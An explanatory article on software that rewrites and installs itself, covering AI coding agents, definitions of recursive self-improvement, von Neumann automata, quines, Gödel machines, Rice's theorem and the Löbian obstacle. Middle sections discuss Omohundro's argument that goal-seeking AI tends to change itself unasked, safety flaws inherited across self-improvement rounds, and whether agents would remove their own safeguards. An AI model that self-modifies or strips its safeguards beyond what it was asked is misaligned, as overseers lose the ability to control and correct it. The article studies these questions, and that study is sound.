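# Computer systems that write and install their own software, and how they might evolve

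## What does it mean for a computer system to write and install its own software?

A self-rewriting system is a computer system that changes its own program code and then runs the changed version, which can make further changes. Programmers have written small systems like this for decades. Language models that write working code have since made self-rewriting a practical way to build software, and several AI companies now openly discuss the prospect of AI that develops its own successors. The subject draws on computing and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals). It also draws on evolutionary biology, because programs that copy themselves with changes form lines of descent much as organisms do.

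### Programs as data

Source code is the text that a programmer writes in a language such as Python or C. A processor cannot execute that text directly, so another program, a compiler or an interpreter, turns it into elementary steps such as adding two numbers, copying a value to a memory address, or jumping to another instruction. A running program consists of instructions loaded into the computer's memory, together with the data they work on. It is separate from the source file, so editing the file usually does not change the running program until it restarts or loads the new version.

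Almost every computer since the late 1940s has been a stored-program computer, which holds both instructions and data in memory as numbers. On the processors in most desktop PCs, the number 144 can be an instruction to do nothing, while elsewhere in memory it might be the brightness of a pixel. A program can therefore read, copy and alter instructions with the same operations it uses on other data. A compiler, for example, is a program whose output is another program. To protect against attacks, modern operating systems usually stop a program from overwriting its own instructions while it runs, so a program that changes itself normally writes a new file and runs that.

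For most of this history, programs had no general ability to work out which change would help. Foundation models have some of this ability. A foundation model is a large trained neural network, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can read and write code. Its weights are the many billions of numbers inside the network that are set during training. Unlike ordinary code, weights have no line that holds the rule for sorting a list, and nobody can repair a fault by finding the faulty line. Changing them usually takes a training program, data and a lot of computing. In current practice, as the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it, developers train a network to predict human-written text, adjust it in several further stages, and then freeze the weights.

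The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model, made up of its tools, instructions, memory and workflow. An agent is the model and its scaffold together, acting in steps towards a goal. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call the scaffold a "harness" and point out that running a model in a loop with tools and memory makes it an agent, whereas calling it once does not. They also note that people can inspect and edit a scaffold from outside, and so can the agent. This makes the scaffold the most concrete part of itself that an agent can rewrite.

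### Writing, testing and installing

A system that produces its own software must write a change, test it, and install the result so that the new version replaces or joins the one already running. Many familiar systems do only some of these steps.

A phone that updates automatically installs new software but doesn't write it. The company's engineers write and test the new version. The phone then downloads it, checks a digital signature to confirm where it came from, replaces the old files and restarts.

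Autonomic computing goes a little further. IBM began the initiative in 2001, when networks were becoming too complicated for administrators to manage by hand. It aimed to build systems that configure, repair, tune and protect themselves. The standard design is a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. In a group of servers behind a shopping website, for example, sensors record response times, the analysis step detects that two machines are overloaded, the planning step selects a third to add, and the execution step starts it and redirects some of the traffic. People set the policy and wrote every program involved. The system selects among arrangements that its designers made possible, and it can do all this without writing new code.

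Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company whose model, Claude, works as a coding agent and writes most of the new code. An automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for defects before it enters the codebase, and engineers still direct the work. Chen and colleagues classify such systems by who validates a change. A person may review every change, or may audit outcomes while an automatic signal handles the routine checks. In what they call a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review. Nearly all the research in their survey keeps a human auditor.

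A new version can replace the old one or be stored alongside it. A faulty replacement can leave the system unable to repair itself, so well-designed updaters keep the previous version as a backup. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that edits its own scaffold, instead stores working descendants in an archive from which later versions can start.

### What a system can change

A system's "own software" can range from a number in a configuration file to the program that trains the next model. Sorting the cases into rough levels helps to distinguish them.

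| What changes | Example | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | How many times to retry a failed step | How the existing program runs |
| Notes and instructions | A sheet of problem-solving tips, revised after each task | What the model reads next time |
| Scaffold code | A new tool for editing part of a file | What the agent can do |
| The procedure that proposes changes | A new method of diagnosing failures and drafting edits | How later changes come about |
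| Weights and training code | A model trained on data that an earlier model generated | The underlying ability to read and write code |
| Tests and selection rule | A revised scoring program | What counts as better |
| Hardware | The layout of a chip for later models | The speed and cost of everything above |

The order is not strict, because a system can train new weights using a fixed procedure, or redesign a chip without changing its own tests.

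One important distinction is between tuning settings and changing code. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) writes ordinary tuning as x(t+1) = Ω(x(t); D), where a fixed search procedure Ω adjusts the settings x within a fixed design space D. It writes redesign as S(t+1) = Ψ(S(t), R(t), C(t)), where S is the agent's whole design, R is the test results, and C is a set of constraints such as human oversight and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code). S includes the machinery that searches and acts, so each round may begin with a different search procedure. By this standard, a new retry count is weak evidence of self-design, and a new way of editing files is much stronger evidence.

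A system goes a step further when it changes the procedure that proposes its changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives an example from robotics, in which a robot's training system detects that its data contain too few cases of objects slipping, revises how it gathers experience, and uses the revised method in later training. It has then changed the process that produces skill, as well as the skill. This is easy to confuse with a system that writes new reward code (the program that scores a robot's behaviour during training) and trains the next controller with it, but leaves the generator that wrote the code unchanged. The reward code carries over to the next round, but the generator does not improve. The kind of file that changed is therefore not enough to show whether a system has changed how it improves itself.

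Frozen weights may limit how much a system can improve through changes lower on the ladder. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) divides a coding agent into frozen weights and the changeable code around them. New tools and workflows can expand the range of results the agent can reach, perhaps for a long time. Once they stop expanding it, performance levels off at or below a ceiling that depends on the weights, and only changing the weights or the network's architecture can raise that ceiling. The paper calls the ceiling plausible, which seems right, and warns against treating frozen weights as proof that improvement will soon stop.

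Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, meaning whatever mechanism assigns a score, because "better" has no meaning without one. If a system can rewrite its evaluator, its score may rise because its work has improved or because the test has become easier, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

### Recursive self-improvement and its several definitions

In its simplest sense, recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each version of a system helps to produce a better next version. It overlaps with self-rewriting, but either can occur without the other. A polymorphic virus changes its code from copy to copy to evade antivirus scanners, but it need not get better at anything. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites such viruses as an example of self-modification, the lowest level in a classification by the computer scientist Roman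 Yampolskiy. Conversely, a laboratory's staff and its models may together build a better model without any program changing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts that as recursive improvement too, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

Researchers set the threshold at different levels. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system help modify itself, keep the modification, and use the revised system in later work and later improvement. An agent that maintains its own instructions could qualify. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) require that a change the system keeps also alter how it produces the next one. That excludes an agent that collects better notes under a fixed rule. It clearly includes Hyperagents, a system that pairs an agent for doing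 tasks with an editable second agent that improves the first. Yampolskiy's "strong" level also requires the improving mechanism to get better, and as of July 2026 *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* found no deployed system that had convincingly reached it.

The companies differ at least as much in how they use the term. *From AGI to ASI* uses it for AI that speeds up its own research and development, and even its narrowest version covers code, architectures, chip designs and manufacturing processes. It says weak loops of this kind are "arguably already at play". Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, including at least new weights and training code, and says it has not reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mentions "RSI" and "full RSI" without defining either. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Research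 Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, says the team's purpose is to build systems that accelerate and ultimately conduct research.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much of the system changes and how much of the work people still do. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, since developers use one generation of models to write code for the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). Anthropic's "not yet" does not contradict this, because whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition used.

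### Why a goal might lead to self-improvement

A thermostat is goal-seeking in a minimal sense. It compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating to reduce the difference. IBM's monitoring loop does the same with more variables. Neither needs anything like a wish. A simple thermostat has no model of the future, so it cannot accept a worse result now to get a better one later. A chess program can look ahead, but it can only make chess moves. An agent built on a foundation model takes a goal in words and chooses among a very wide range of actions, including commands that edit files, some of which may contain its own scaffold.

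Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that this kind of goal-seeking tends to lead to self-improvement. He considers a system that picks whichever action it predicts will best serve its goal. One possible action is to change its own software or hardware. Most actions bring a single benefit, whereas a faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps with everything the system does afterwards. For almost any goal, then, the system will rank some change to itself above the alternatives. Omohundro calls this tendency a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

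Whether a system benefits from changing its own software depends partly on how much work it has left. Suppose a change takes ten hours to make and then speeds up all later work by 5 per cent. It saves time overall only if more than 210 hours of work remain. The change would therefore be worthwhile for a system with a year of work ahead, but not for an agent that must finish a task by lunchtime.

The argument therefore assumes that a system has a lasting goal, can change itself, and has some skill in predicting what a change will do. It also assumes that the goal survives the change. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) warned that a modification that subtly shifted a system's goals would spoil its entire future, as judged by its present goals. He concluded that such a system would study itself closely before changing anything. He doubted that locking away its code would prevent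 self-improvement, because a capable system could build a changeable layer on top of the fixed one. Today's coding agents have roughly that structure, with editable scaffolds over frozen weights, although people built it for them.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. He notes that nobody has a reliable way to make a more capable system share its maker's goals. An AI that produced an improved AI would therefore risk creating a powerful competitor, as humans do now, and so it has a reason to hold back. How much this weakens Omohundro's case probably depends on what the system changes. A better file-search tool leaves the weights and the stated goal unchanged, so the worry barely applies, but it applies more strongly to training new weights. Competition could also override the caution, since a system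 that held back might fall behind one that did not.

Today's self-rewriting agents try to improve themselves because their developers told them to, so none of this reasoning is needed to explain them. Omohundro's argument is about what a capable system would do without being asked.

### When software can evolve

Programs can also improve or spread through selection, which requires no goal. Biologists usually state three conditions for evolution by selection. Individuals must vary. Offspring must inherit some of that variation, so that they resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large. Some variants must also leave more offspring than others because of their differences. If only luck determines which variants leave more offspring, the population changes by drift rather than by selection.

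Software can meet these conditions, since they don't require cells or DNA. Inheritance is easy because a computer almost always copies a file without error. Variation can come from random alterations or from an agent that reads a record of its own failures and writes a repair. Either source satisfies the conditions, though the choice of source may affect the speed of the process.

Whether some versions leave more descendants than others depends on how they are installed. An automatic update puts the same version on millions of phones, which involves a lot of copying but hardly any variation. A system that replaces itself one version at a time has a single line of descent, and selection can act only when a test accepts or rejects a candidate. When new versions are added to the old ones, many variants coexist, and those that become parents more often leave more descendants. Descendants can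 inherit faults along with useful changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats selection and inheritance as ways for a safety problem to persist or grow across rounds of self-improvement. This can happen whenever the test that decides which versions survive does not check for the problem.

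## How can a program contain, copy and rewrite its own description?

Inheritance requires each new version to carry the information for making the next one. For a machine that copies itself, this seems to cause an infinite regress. The machine needs a description of everything it must build, including the description, which would therefore have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on. A factory blueprint that shows the blueprint hanging on the factory wall has the same problem, because the small blueprint would have to show a smaller one.

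### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round the regress in the 1940s. His machine has four parts:

- a constructor, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which operates the other two in the right order
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller, but not of itself

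To reproduce, the controller passes the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. It then passes the same description to the copier, which duplicates it. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts the machine. The offspring has all four parts and can repeat the process. This avoids the regress because the machine uses the description first as instructions and then as text to copy. The copier doesn't need a description of the text, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language.

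Similarly, in living cells, some machinery reads DNA to make proteins, and other machinery copies it for the next generation. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) note in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that von Neumann separated these two uses before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The double use of the description also explains heredity. Suppose the description includes an extra part, such as a gripper, and an error in the description makes the gripper longer. The constructor builds the longer gripper and the copier duplicates the altered description, so later generations have longer grippers too. If an accident bends the parent's gripper, the offspring still has a straight one because the description hasn't changed. An error in the part of the description that specifies the copier will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

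Because the constructor follows any valid description, a machine can also build something more complicated than itself. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) therefore count von Neumann's machines as both general-purpose manufacturers and machines that could evolve greater complexity.

Von Neumann worked out the details in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. His cells had 29 possible states, and estimates of the machine's size range from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. Later designs were far smaller. The computer scientist Christopher Langton's self-reproducing loop needs only 86 cells, each with eight possible states. Unlike von Neumann's machine, it cannot carry out arbitrary computations, but it still reproduces by transcribing a description.

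### A program that prints itself

A program that prints its own source code seems to face the same regress, since it would have to contain its whole text in quotation marks, including the quotation. Programmers call a program that manages this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The semicolon outside the quotation marks separates two instructions. The first, `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)'`, stores a 16-character template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `%r` marks where the template's own text belongs.

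The second instruction is `print(s%s)`. The percent sign between the two names makes Python fill the gap in the text on the left with the value on the right. Both are `s`, so Python puts the template into its own gap. In the template, `%r` adds quotation marks around the inserted text, and `%%` produces a single percent sign. The output is therefore `s=`, then the template in quotation marks, then `;print(s%s)`, which together make up the original 31-character program.

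The template does both jobs of von Neumann's description. Python follows it as a pattern for the output and also copies it into the output as text. Changes are also inherited through the template, as they are through von Neumann's description. Adding the comment `#v2` to the end of the program, outside the quotation marks, doesn't affect the output, so the next generation lacks it. If the comment is added to the end of the template instead, it appears both inside and outside the quotation marks in the output and in every later copy.

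A program on an ordinary computer can usually open its own source file, as today's coding agents do. The quine shows that a program can have its complete description even without opening that file.

In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, now called the recursion theorem. Whatever a program can do with a text it is given, some program can do with its own text. More exactly, let g(x, y) be any computation that takes a program's text x and an input y. Then there is a program e that, given any y, produces g(e, y). For example, e is a quine if g prints x, and e writes a modified version of itself if g prints an altered version of x.

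By an equivalent form of the theorem, any procedure that turns every program into another program leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged. So no automatic rewriter can improve the behavior of every program.

A quine prints a description of the copying mechanism but, as Cotler and colleagues point out, does not build another mechanism. The Python interpreter does the copying, and the quine doesn't copy the interpreter. To show that this difference matters, they designed a cellular automaton that can run any computation but cannot support non-trivial self-replication. In it, moving heads read and write symbols along a row of cells and mark the cells they visit. A head halts when it reaches a cell marked by another head, so no head can pass information to another or turn it into a copy of itself.

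This is a small obstacle for ordinary software, because the operating system will load and run any valid program file. But it means self-copying programs depend on machinery they do not reproduce. Cotler and colleagues observe the same about Tierra, an early system of evolving programs.

### What a line of changing machines can compute

A program that can write a modified successor can start a line of descent, and the line might compute things that no single member can. Wiedermann (2005), in *Autopoietic Automata*, studied this possibility with very simple machines. Each has a finite set of internal states and a table that gives the next state and the output for every state and input symbol. Such a machine cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets.

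Wiedermann's machines can also read their own tables. In a reproducing mode, a machine reads its table and writes another, possibly different, which becomes its offspring's program. Wiedermann takes the physical process of reproduction for granted and studies only the information that passes between generations.

A single machine gains no computing power from reading its table, since its states could have held the same information. But Wiedermann proved that a lineage of machines can do whatever a Turing machine can do. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and the version in the proof also receives an endless stream of inputs and may have several permitted next steps. The proof starts with a machine whose states represent every possible arrangement of a small memory. When the computation needs another memory cell, the machine writes a larger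 table for an offspring, which continues from the same point. In the bracket example, a descendant with more states takes over when the brackets become too deeply nested. The tables grow exponentially with the size of the memory, so this method is impractical for building a computer.

The extra power comes from growth, and it is limited to what an ordinary program could compute with enough memory. Rewriting may help a system find a good program or run faster, but in this model it does not let the system solve problems that ordinary computers cannot.

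Wiedermann also constructed a machine whose descendants include every possible machine of this type, provided that each receives inputs that let it reproduce. It does this by generating all kinds of variations, whether or not they are useful. No general method can determine, for every starting machine and sequence of inputs, whether the lineage will continue forever.

### The Gödel machine

A system that can write any successor still needs a way to recognise a good one. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict rule that the system should install a change only after proving that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that starts with a problem solver, possibly a poor one, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

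The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, the text of the initial program, the rewards and costs of actions, and whatever the designer assumes about the environment. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability. Including the program's own text causes no regress, for the reason that a quine can print itself. A final set of axioms defines the utility function, which is the quantity to maximise. A typical choice is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life:

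u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E means the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add to a proof only by inserting an axiom, recording an observed part of memory or applying a valid rule of inference, so no invalid proof can arise. They can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software. The search continues until it produces a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

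u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(keep running the present program at time t)

A routine then checks whether there is still time to act before t. If so, it changes a stored "switch bit" from 0 to 1 and transfers control to the candidate, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that any change the machine accepts is "globally optimal" in a particular sense. Keeping the present program includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of better candidates the search might find later. Suppose switching now would bring an expected reward of 100, but waiting would bring 120 because a better rewrite is likely to turn up. The target theorem is then false, and the machine keeps searching. An accepted rewrite is therefore better than waiting, given the axioms, the utility function and the present searcher,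 but it may not be the best possible program.

The same rule protects the machine's goal, because the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement scores better under the existing one. This would address Omohundro's worry about modifications that subtly shift a system's goals, if the axioms are true and the original utility function is the one its designers wanted.

The Gödel machine has not become a practical way to build AI, mainly because few useful changes have provable benefits. Schmidhuber's easy case is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's own subroutines and takes almost no time to make. By contrast, nobody has axioms that would prove whether a coding agent benefits from adding "read the tests before editing" to its instructions. The answer depends on how a network with billions of weights responds and on what tasks people give the agent.

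As Schmidhuber says, the axioms can include probabilities, but someone has to choose those probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that such choices are arbitrary, so proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates. The objection seems right for changes whose benefits depend on the outside world, but it has less force for a faster sorting routine, whose advantage depends mostly on how the computer works.

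The search can also be very slow. In Schmidhuber's example, each proof-writing program gets a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. With 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 50²⁰, or 10³⁴. Theorists call this search optimal because the delay is a constant factor, however large. The machine could in principle prove that a faster search would be better, but it must use the slow search to find that proof. Automated theorem proving has improved greatly since 2003, so the lack of accurate axioms about the world is likely to be the longer-lasting problem.

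Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but replies that humans cannot do much without a proof either. His reply is hard to accept, since engineers constantly adopt changes without proof because they worked when tried.

### Rice's theorem

A proof-based system also faces limits that better axioms and faster computers would not remove. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that either all programs have it or none do.

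Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M in a sandbox and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if M finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. He treats "remains safe after its next self-modification" as another property of behaviour and proves that no algorithm can decide it for every system. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting, automatically checked guarantee of safety.

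The theorem rules out only a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program. It still allows proofs that particular programs are safe, and checkers that sometimes answer "don't know". It also does not apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length.

A self-rewriting system can also choose its successors, so it can limit itself to programs that come with proofs. Schmidhuber similarly replies that a Gödel machine ignores rewrites whose value it cannot establish, and that the infinite range of inputs in Rice's theorem matters little to a machine with a limited lifetime. However, the machine will reject some good rewrites. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that a simple checker can verify, but considers it a sacrifice of generality. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a system loses by considering only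 successors it can verify.

Gumbau Mezquita attributes another reply to Melo and colleagues, which is to restrict the system to finite programs that always halt. He grants that checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle, though it may take impossibly long. But self-modification may produce a different finite system, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can check a property across all finite systems. This rules out a universal guarantee, but not a policy of checking each new version before installing it.

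### The Löbian obstacle

Checking each version becomes harder when the successor will approve later changes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's "tiling agents problem", in which an agent tries to make sure it can trust its future selves to serve its goals. The name refers to how the desired property should repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor.

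Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that an action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot predict everything a more capable successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

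The middle step is the problem. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can prove X itself. So if T could prove that sentence for every X, it could prove every X, including "1 = 2". Consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic therefore cannot prove that everything they prove is true.

The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose the axioms at level 10 include the assumption that proofs at level 9 are correct, those at level 9 include the same assumption about level 8, and so on. A level-10 agent can then approve a level-9 successor, but each successor can prove less than the agent it replaces, and after ten replacements no lower levels are left.

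The obstacle blocks this general argument for trusting an equal, but it does not make self-modification impossible or show that a successor will be unsafe. An agent may still be able to prove that a new sorting routine gives the same output as the old one. The obstacle does seem to affect the Gödel machine, because a proof that a faster proof searcher is worth having would normally assume that the theorems the searcher finds will be true. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

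The obstacle also applies to reasoners with limited computing power. Critch (2016) developed a version of Löb's theorem for them in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Other responses to the obstacle change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) has agents reason about which statements they may assert, rather than which are true. It also describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, while their reasoning power never falls below a chosen level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, then presents two that avoid the obstacle.

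It may also help to prove something weaker than safety. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a program that can accept itself or a modified version of itself as a successor if the successor cannot lose in fewer steps than the present program. The argument that such a program never loses relies on the axioms of arithmetic being sound, which readers can assume but the program cannot prove. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), the program proves that proofs of safety will exist later, instead of proving safety directly.

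Perhaps the most promising reply is to stop requiring proof before each action. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility, which do not face Löb's obstacle. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, its response to every possible situation, at once. Any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward effect as some policy without it. If only outward behaviour affects the results, the agent can never gain by modifying itself, so it has no reason to remove its own safeguards.

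Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen every response never has to trust a successor whose decisions it cannot predict. Their second theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time, but it assumes the agent's separate choices fit together well. They say this comes close to assuming the trust they want to explain. Neither theorem covers the harder problem in *Embedded Agency*, where the successor is more intelligent than the agent that builds it.

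### Testing a change instead

Testing removes the need for a proof but doesn't provide certainty. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber and colleagues used the success-story algorithm, which let a learning program modify itself and later undid changes that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses tests instead of proof.

A test can detect a benefit that nobody knows how to prove, but it gives direct evidence only about the tasks it includes and may miss effects on later learning. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) examines when changes that seem rational preserve the conditions needed for learning. Testing present performance does not answer that question.

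Chance also inflates the winning score when a system tests many variants and keeps the best. Suppose 100 variants of an agent all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and each attempts 100 tasks. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the scores is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. About two-thirds of the variants will score between 45 and 55 per cent, but the highest score will average about 62.5 per cent. With 10 variants it would average about 58 per cent, and with 1,000 about 66 per cent. The winner would appear to be a large improvement, but it would average 50 per cent in a new test.

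In practice some variants really are better. Suppose that the 100 true success rates follow a bell curve around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest scorer will then tend to be both better than average and lucky. How much of its lead is real depends on the size of the test:

| Tasks per variant | Winner's average apparent gain | Winner's average true gain |
|---|---|---|
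| 100 | 13.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 400 | 8.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 2,500 | 5.6 points | 4.5 points |

The real fraction of the gain equals the variance of the true success rates divided by the total variance of the scores. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) With 100 tasks, this is 4/(4 + 25), or about 14 per cent. A longer test reduces the noise, which shrinks the exaggeration and leads to a better choice of winner.

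An inflated score can also hold back later improvement. Suppose the winner of the 100-task test becomes the parent of the next version, with a recorded score of 63.5 per cent and a true success rate of 51.9 per cent. A child with a true rate of 55 per cent is better, but has only about a 4 per cent chance of beating the recorded score in its own 100-task test. Retesting the parent on fresh tasks removes the inflation on average, unless the system retests many candidates and again records only the highest score.

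## Is software that rewrites itself self-organising or autopoietic?

A program that tests and installs its own replacements has a reasonable claim to be self-organising, depending on what one measures, and a much weaker claim to be autopoietic. Self-organisation is an increase in a system's order that no outside agent imposes step by step. Autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", is narrower. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components and boundary, as a living cell does.

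### Ashby's argument

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early cybernetician, separated two meanings of "self-organising" in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962). The term can mean that separate parts join up, as nerve cells do in an embryo. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes him as calling this "perfectly straightforward". The term can also mean that a machine changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one, and Ashby held that no machine can do this alone.

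Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes a system from each state to the next. If the state is s and the rule is f, then s(t+1) = f(s(t)). For the machine to reorganise itself, f would have to change because of s. But a rule that changes with the state in a definite way is just a longer fixed rule that covers every state. If something outside the machine changes f, the machine is not organising itself. If we count that outside thing as part of the machine, the enlarged machine has a fixed rule again. The statistician Cosma Shalizi sets out the argument along these lines in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*.

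To see how this applies to code, suppose a program holds a number x and a multiplier p, and at each step it multiplies x by p and then sets p to 3. If x starts at 5 and p at 2, then x goes 5, 10, 30, 90. Someone watching only x would see a machine that doubled its number once and then reorganised itself to triple it, but someone who also watched p would see the same rule applied at every step, with (x, p) becoming (px, 3). In self-modifying code, the program's text corresponds to p. The text changes, but the interpreter always runs it by the same rules.

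Ashby concluded that a machine can appear to organise itself only if it is coupled to another machine, and that "self" must then include both. He had built an example, the homeostat, which rewired itself when its readings went out of bounds and stopped when they settled. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of Ashby's essay, attributes this behaviour to an upper level that reset the lower one at random, rather than to an innate tendency to change.

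Self-rewriting agents have a similar structure. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own scaffold, but a separate outer program chooses which version to edit next and scores the result. Agents that can edit their own improvement procedure can change more of the system, but never all of it.

*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes an agent system that can change an unusually large part of itself. The system consists of small programs, called members, that exchange messages within groups called channels. A language model writes new members and a compiler tests them. The system also keeps a text description of itself, from which it builds offspring as von Neumann's automaton does. The description even includes the runtime, the program that delivers messages and enforces the rules.

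In one experiment, Xie installed a new member that packaged an altered runtime for the next generation. The parent kept running under the old runtime, while its child and grandchild ran under the new one, which marked every record they kept. The machine's rules therefore changed between generations, but Xie wrote the change, and the same Python interpreter ran every version.

Ashby's argument seems sound, but it rules out organisms as well as machines, since a brain that learns also follows fixed laws of physics. Shalizi doubts that most people mean anything so strict by self-organisation. In an older sense, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* traces to the 1950s, a self-organising system changes its basic structure in response to its experience and environment. A coding agent that edits its scaffold after reading a log of its failures clearly fits that definition.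 Ashby's argument is more useful as a reminder to look for the part that stays fixed, such as the interpreter, the tests or the outer loop, because whoever controls that part strongly influences what the rest becomes.

Dalek also organises itself in Ashby's easier sense, in which parts join up. Xie gave the language model a task specifying two members, a hub that keeps a list of machines and a reporter that contacts them. Two offspring inherited both members. Each offspring registered with the parent's hub, received the other machines' addresses and opened the connections itself, rather than Xie making them. All three machines were in contact six seconds after the first offspring started.

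### Measuring order

In an essay from 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster (2003) proposed a measure of order that does not depend on settling Ashby's question. It uses entropy, the average uncertainty about which state a system is in. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It reaches its maximum, Hmax, when all the states are equally likely. The measure of order is the redundancy:

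R = 1 − H/Hmax

R is 0 when the system is as disordered as it can be and 1 when its state is certain. By this definition, a system is self-organising while R is rising.

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a failed test by reading the log, retrying, searching the web or giving up. At first it chooses at random, but then it rewrites its instructions and begins to favour reading the log.

| Version of the agent | How often it uses each response | H | Hmax | R |
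|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| With new instructions | ½, ¼, ⅛, ⅛ | 1.75 | 2 | 0.125 |
| With four more responses that it never uses | ½, ¼, ⅛, ⅛, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Gives up every time | 1 for giving up, 0 for the rest | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The second row shows the kind of change most people have in mind. The third is odd because four useless additions more than triple R, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. R rises because the agent could now have been disordered in more ways.

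Von Foerster knew that his definition allowed R to rise through growth. R rises whenever H × (rate of change of Hmax) is greater than Hmax × (rate of change of H). He considered the objection that pouring sand into a bucket would then make the bucket self-organising. He answered that loose sand also adds disorder, so R would rise only if someone placed the new grains in order. This answer doesn't cover unused tools, which add no disorder. Ashby solved the problem more simply in a 1961 definition, quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, that counts rising redundancy as self-organisation only when H falls.

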